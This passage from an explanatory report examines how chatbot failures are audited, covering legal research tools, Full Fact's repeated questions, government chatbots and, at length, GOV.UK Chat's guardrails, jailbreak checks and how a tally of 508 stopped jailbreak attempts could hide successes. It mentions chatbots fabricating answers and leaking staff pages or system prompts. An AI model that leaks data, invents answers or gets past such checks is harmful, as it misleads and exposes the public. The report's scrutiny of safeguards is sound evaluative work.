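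expected reports = conversations × failure rate × share noticed × share made public

Two assistants can produce the same number of public failure reports even if one fails 50 times as often as the other. Suppose each handles a million conversations a year. The first fails in 10,000 of them, but users notice only 1% of the failures and publicise a tenth of those. The second fails in only 200, but users notice half of the failures and again publicise a tenth of those. Each assistant would produce ten reports.

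Whether anyone notices a chatbot's mistake can depend on whether it promises too much or too little. Moffatt discovered the error because the chatbot promised money that the airline then refused to pay. If it had wrongly denied that reduced fares existed, Moffatt might have paid full price and never learned of the mistake. Leaks are even easier to miss, because the customer who received the shop's staff page has no reason to complain and the shop may never read the conversation. In laboratory tests, models disclosed secrets even when nobody was trying to trick them, so a short list of public leaks is weak evidence that leaks are rare.

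Embarrassing failures and those with famous victims also get more publicity. A hijacked celebrity account makes a better story than a wrong postage rule, even if the wrong rule misleads more people.

Professional fact-checkers notice more, but they choose what to look at. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Fact-checkers tend to examine footage already spreading with a false description, which is probably where chatbots do worst. An audit avoids some of these problems because the auditor chooses the questions before seeing the answers.

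### Legal research tools

The best-known audit of commercial retrieval-based assistants is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University. *Hallucination-Free?* tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers, which search large collections of cases and statutes before answering. The companies had promoted these tools as avoiding or greatly reducing fabrication. LexisNexis, for example, promised linked citations free of hallucinations.

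That promise covered only the citations, so Magesh and colleagues used a broader test. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. They wrote or selected 202 questions, including some with false premises, and judged the answers by hand.

Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on about 33%. GPT-4, without access to the legal databases, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but the tools still made far too many errors for a lawyer to skip reading the cases.

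Lexis+ AI was more useful than Ask Practical Law AI, although the two had the same error rate. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI kept its error rate down largely by giving incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which left fewer than a quarter answered accurately.

With 202 questions, chance could move a rate of 17% by about 5 percentage points up or down, and a rate of 33% by about 6. The gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool is wider than chance would be likely to produce. The choice of questions is a bigger source of doubt. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, based on how customers used the Westlaw tool, found it about 90% accurate. The two results could both be right, because the researchers included questions meant to be difficult. But the company chose its own questions and graded its own product, so outsiders had less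 reason to trust its figure.

Thomson Reuters did not at first let the researchers use its Westlaw tool, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. The company gave them access to the Westlaw tool only after they had published early results. All of these tests date from 2024, and language models have improved so much since then that the rates are a poor guide to what lawyers can buy in late 2026. The method would work as well on the current products.

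### The same questions every day

Asking a model each question only once doesn't show whether a mistake is persistent or occasional. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes how the charity asks leading models the same questions every day and records the replies. The charity scores them on whether they are factual, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent, and fair on matters of public debate.

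Full Fact published the first results in autumn 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. They cover ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's team judged the replies by hand against benchmark answers it had prepared.

The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none of them repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. They did worse when a policy or figure had changed, sometimes presenting old information as current. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent replies, and one model stopped answering coherently.

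An answer might change overnight because the software picks each token partly at random, a web search may return different pages, or the company may have updated the model. Full Fact tests from outside, so it can record a change more easily than explain it. The cause hardly matters to a user. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on one day in seven, someone who tests it on one random day has a 6-in-7 chance of missing the problem.

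Repeating a question does much less to show how a chatbot would handle other questions. Asking one chatbot 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers, but many of them will be nearly the same. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers such a set is worth with this formula:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers to each question, and ρ measures how similar answers to the same question are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. With n at 1,540, m at 70 and ρ at 0.5, the answers provide only as much information as about 43 independent ones. Adding more questions would help more than repeating the same ones for more weeks. The persuasion experiments at Wharton had the same limitation.

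A much larger audit, which the group Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from the company Dewey Digital, covered the 2026 US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers from seven products to common voter questions about 63 closely fought races. The audit found inaccurate and outdated information, substantial differences in accuracy between products, and significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish.

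This audit's sample covered many races, as a comparison between languages requires. Reading every answer for two minutes each would take one person about 5,000 hours, so audits this large generally have to use software for much of the judging. Smaller audits can have experts judge every answer, as Full Fact did and as the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC did in 2025, when journalists reviewed AI assistants' answers about the news.

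Some audits are more encouraging. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. These findings are consistent with the Full Fact result and suggest that current chatbots aren't equally gullible about everything they retrieve, since rebuttals of widely reported falsehoods are often easy to find.

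### America.gov in its first days

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about federal services and information, and promised "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the official who led the chatbot's development said Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok had helped to build it.

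On the same day, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country. Céline Gounder, an internist and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, asked the new chatbot 37 health questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She found that it got some things right and others wrong, as she reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published the day after the launch.

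A medical specialist is well placed to judge such answers. But 37 questions is a small sample, and a reporter has good reason to choose subjects on which the government's position is disputed. Even if the chatbot had answered 37 randomly chosen questions correctly, its error rate could still have been as high as about 8%. A test like this can reveal particular errors that matter to patients, but not how often the chatbot misleads people who ask about passport renewals or tax forms.

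Restricting the chatbot to official sources also makes it harder to tell why an answer is wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. If one of their pages were wrong about vaccines, the chatbot could accurately repeat the error, and the page would need correcting.

The chatbot also changed while people were testing it. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, though it still debunked some of his other claims. Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) found that the chatbot answered some users' questions about the election and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol but refused to answer other users.

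These refusals show why auditors shouldn't treat every abstention as caution. A chatbot may give the same polite refusal because its documents lack the answer, because a filter has misfired, or because its operator has told it to avoid the subject. An auditor who knew that the official documents contained the answer could at least rule out the first explanation.

### The Home Office's policy search

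Caseworkers who decide asylum claims at the UK's Home Office can consult a chat tool called Asylum Policy Search, which finds and rewrites information about conditions and policy in different countries. It uses GPT-4o, and all asylum decision-makers have had access to it since July 2025. A separate tool summarises asylum interviews.

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, spent six months investigating both and published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* in October 2026. Two members of parliament, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, questioned ministers on its behalf, and it combined the ministers' replies with six responses to freedom of information requests. The organisation did not put questions to the search tool or mark its answers.

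Open Rights Group concluded from these documents that the Home Office has no quality check on the text the search tool generates. The department refused to release key information about staff training, the tools' prompts and how it tests them. Ministers answered questions, but the organisation says the government's replies sometimes contradicted one another. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and wants both tools suspended, so its description of the rollout as careless is the view of an opponent. Its conclusion about the missing quality check is more specific, and the Home Office could rebut it by publishing its procedures.

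The inquiry gives no error rate for the search tool. In the Home Office's pilot of the *summary* tool, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete enough to be removed, and later spot checks found a higher error rate. For the search tool, 5% of caseworkers said they were not confident in its accuracy. That could mean the tool is accurate, or that its mistakes are hard to notice, since a caseworker who knew the policy well enough to spot a missing exception would have had less need to ask.

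Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. The number of checks matters more than the percentage when estimating an error rate. If there were 10,000 summaries, the experts would have checked 30, and even if they found no mistakes, the error rate could still be 10%. The checks also don't help people whose summaries weren't checked.

Joren and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o, and found that models often gave wrong answers when the retrieved passages were insufficient. This is a reason to test the search tool's answers. A country report may describe how a group is treated in the capital but omit the province a claimant fled. Auditors could test how the tool handles such gaps by asking it real policy questions, removing the necessary passage for half of them, and having asylum lawyers judge the answers without knowing which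 half each came from. GOV.UK Chat, the government's assistant for the public, has been through published pilots, so this kind of scrutiny is possible in government.

Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Moffatt could compare the chatbot's promise with what the airline paid, but according to Open Rights Group, the Home Office doesn't tell asylum claimants when it has used AI to summarise their case or country information. A claimant refused because a summary left out an exception may not know there was a summary to check.

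## GOV.UK Chat: the record of one guarded assistant

The Home Office would not release its search tool's prompts or explain how it tests them. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, has published much more about GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers the public's questions from government guidance. Unlike most operators, GDS has explained why it chose particular guardrails and what happened once they were in use.

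### From prototype to app

In July 2023, GDS built a prototype that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write answers. It tested the prototype on colleagues and then on a dozen users before inviting 1,000 people to try it. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found the answers useful. But the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, and the prototype fabricated a few, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

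Two public pilots followed, one on the web that began in 2024 and one in the GOV.UK app in October 2025. By July 2025 the team had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude. GDS released Chat to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity and announced it on 14 May. By then, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and Chat was performing as well as it had in the recent pilot.

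In August 2026 Chat was still available only in the app, and GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental. GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026), posted in July, reported over 600,000 downloads of the app and "thousands" of people using Chat. Neither post gave new figures for accuracy or jailbreaks.

### Giving the model little to reveal

The shop's assistant could repeat the staff page because its search could find it. GOV.UK has a similar problem because departments sometimes have to publish personal data for legal reasons. GDS therefore filters the site's roughly 700,000 pages before Chat can search them. The filter uses metadata, such as document type, to remove whole documents that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable. About 100,000 pages remain, according to GDS's official description of the tool, *DSIT* (the initials of its parent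 department). Removing whole documents is simpler than searching every sentence for names, but it also removes any useful guidance they contain.

Software then splits the remaining pages into chunks, which by coincidence also number about 700,000. The prototype had processed whole pages, some of which were too long for it. Each chunk keeps the headings above it, so the model can receive a paragraph about a deadline along with the heading that shows who has to meet it. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the search also favours certain document types to bring up more current guidance.

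Before storing a question or sending it to a model, the software checks it for text that matches the pattern of a phone number, email address or card number. If it finds any, it rejects the whole question and tells the user. This keeps out much personal data, but it also blocks some reasonable questions. For example, users can't include the sender's address when they ask whether an email really came from the tax office. According to GDS's description, any run of 16 digits counts as a card number, so a question containing a long reference number could be rejected too. Pattern matching also can't detect names or illnesses. If personal data gets through, GDS expects the check on the answer to catch any that the model repeats.

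A language model then sorts questions by intent and chooses a response from a fixed set. For example, Chat returns a greeting and responds to a request for advice by suggesting where else to look. It can also ask users to clarify ambiguous questions, which often led the prototype to fabricate answers. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, Chat gives a partial answer.

One check looks for jailbreaks in the question before the model writes an answer, and another examines the finished answer for problems such as advice or an unsuitable tone. The live guardrails GDS lists do not include a check that the sources support each claim, so a polite, neutral answer with an invented deadline might pass. GDS measures how well the sources support the answers when it evaluates the system, and it links every answer to its sources so that users can check it themselves.

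This design limits what a successful jailbreak could achieve. Chat might produce something offensive or dangerous, but it can't pay out money or open a tax record. Its most sensitive text is probably its own prompts. GDS made the code public in January 2025 but kept the prompts private. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2025) explains that GDS's tests had shown the prompts would give an attacker "a significant advantage". They also contain inflammatory examples of what Chat must not write. Withholding them makes sense, but most of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their system prompts, so the other guardrails need to work even if Chat's prompts leak.

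### One output check instead of several

The team added the check on answers after colleagues trying to break the system exposed problems that the team didn't think better prompts could fix. *Output guardrails*, a GDS decision record from July 2024, compares three designs, which were to make a separate call to a language model for each rule, put all the rules into one call, or train a model specially for the job.

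The team chose to check each answer against all the rules in a single call to GPT-4o. Suppose an answer and the general instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each of five rules takes 100. Five separate calls would process 5,500 tokens, while one combined call would process 1,500. Running the separate calls in parallel would reduce the delay, but they would still cost more and use more of the supplier's quota. The combined check was accurate in the team's tests. The web pilot was also approaching, and the team wanted time to test the whole system.

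The team gave up some transparency and flexibility by combining the rules in one prompt. With separate calls, it could have used a different model for each rule and seen more easily which instruction caused a mistake. A long prompt with many rules may also confuse the model, and the team had not yet examined whether the order of the rules mattered. It stopped work on the specially trained model, so it never found out whether that model would have been better. Users whose answers failed would see a general message that didn't explain which rule had been broken. The version documented in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* in April 2026 still combines the rules, but it lists the numbers of the rules an answer breaks, which helps the developers.

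The team worried more about false positives than misses, because blocking good answers would make Chat less useful. In the decision record, they called misses "acceptable in a closed pilot". That was reasonable for a short trial with selected users, but the argument is weaker now that anyone with the app can use Chat.

### What the pilots measured

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives these figures for the two pilots:

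| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. GDS credits its data scientists and better models for the improvement but doesn't separate their effects, so readers can't tell from the figures how much any one design choice helped.

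Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, Chat answers about 79 of every 100 such questions accurately and 9 inaccurately or incompletely, and leaves 12 unanswered. At that rate, it could have given up to about 1,300 faulty answers to the first 15,000 questions after the release.

GDS tells new users that AI can make mistakes, and describes the risk of inaccuracy as "small" and "unavoidable". A fault in one answer in ten is not that small a risk, even if many of the faults are omissions. An answer that gives the general rule without the exception could lead somebody to lose a benefit. Links help only if people follow them, and the tribunal in Moffatt's case saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. GDS seems to have considered this kind of dispute early on, since its *Pilot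 Technical Architecture* (2024) includes a plan to store Chat's data long-term, partly "in case of any liability issues".

In a survey of app users, 73% found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from the 45 responses in the table, which would give each a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. They are also close to the 2023 prototype's scores of nearly 70% and just under 65%, so they don't show that users like Chat more than they liked the prototype, even though Chat is more accurate.

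### The 508 jailbreak attempts

GDS reports 508 attempts to jailbreak Chat during the two pilots and says that the guardrails stopped every one. A minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, gave the House of Lords the same assurance about the October 2025 pilot, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This looks like an improvement on GDS's earlier internal tests, in which Chat produced some of the outputs the guardrails were meant to prevent, according to GDS's post on jailbreaking, *GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

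How much the result means depends on how GDS counted the attempts, which it doesn't explain. The simplest method would be to count the questions that failed the jailbreak checker. But Chat blocks those questions, so this count would show a perfect record however many attempts got through. An attempt that passed both checks would look like an ordinary conversation unless something else flagged it.

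Suppose people made 520 attempts, of which the checks detected and stopped 508 and the other 12 succeeded. The record would still show 508 out of 508 stopped, but attackers would have succeeded 2.3% of the time. GDS has automated monitoring that flags possible problems for staff, who also read some of the conversations. In the web pilot, though, staff scored fewer than 5% of the answers. In the app pilot they reviewed about half, but only answers to questions within Chat's scope, which may have excluded most jailbreaks.

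The count could also be too high. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary questions, about half of the 508 "attempts" would have come from innocent users. GDS could look for both kinds of mistake by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations, and the shop could do the same with its own guard.

Even if GDS counted every attempt correctly, and each was independent of the others, no successes in 508 attempts would leave some uncertainty about the true success rate. When none of n attempts succeeds, the upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which here is about 0.6%, or one attempt in 170. At that rate, an attacker who made 118 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

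The attempts probably weren't independent, since someone who fails to jailbreak a chatbot is likely to try again with similar wording. They probably didn't all test the same system either. The team had planned the web pilot around OpenAI's models, and the app pilot used Claude Sonnet 4. GDS doesn't say how many attempts came from each pilot, but if they were proportional to the number of questions, only about 51 came from the app pilot. With no successes in 51 attempts, the success rate against the app version, which is the closest to the one GDS released, could still be up to about 6%.

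Future attackers may also be more determined than the people in the pilots. Anthropic's testers needed many thousands of attempts to find a serious weakness in its classifiers, and an attacker with the app can keep trying for months. GDS's official description of Chat says that the government's AI Security Institute and a separate security review both found it resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail.

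### Safer answers take longer

Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds in the pilots. GDS says the newest models have been more powerful but slower, and that it put accuracy first. When it showed 144 people answers at different speeds, they were more satisfied with the faster ones. The government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, nevertheless promised answers "instantly".

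Users in tests liked seeing each answer while the model was still writing it, which could make Chat seem faster. But the output check needs a finished answer, and GDS says redesigning its guardrails to allow this would be a substantial job. Checking each paragraph before displaying it would mean several calls for every answer, which the team had avoided in 2024. A paragraph may also pass the check and be displayed before the next one contradicts it.

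The guardrails also make conversation less natural, and GDS calls balancing the two a central challenge. Someone starting a business might well ask whether to become a sole trader or set up a company. Chat can explain the guidance on both, but it's designed not to recommend one, and if it did, the output check should block the answer. Some pilot users wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information. GDS hopes eventually to transfer such users to staff in the right department.

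It is also experimenting with AI agents that could complete tasks for users. A jailbreak success rate of 0.6% would be much harder to accept in an assistant that could submit a benefit claim or change somebody's address.
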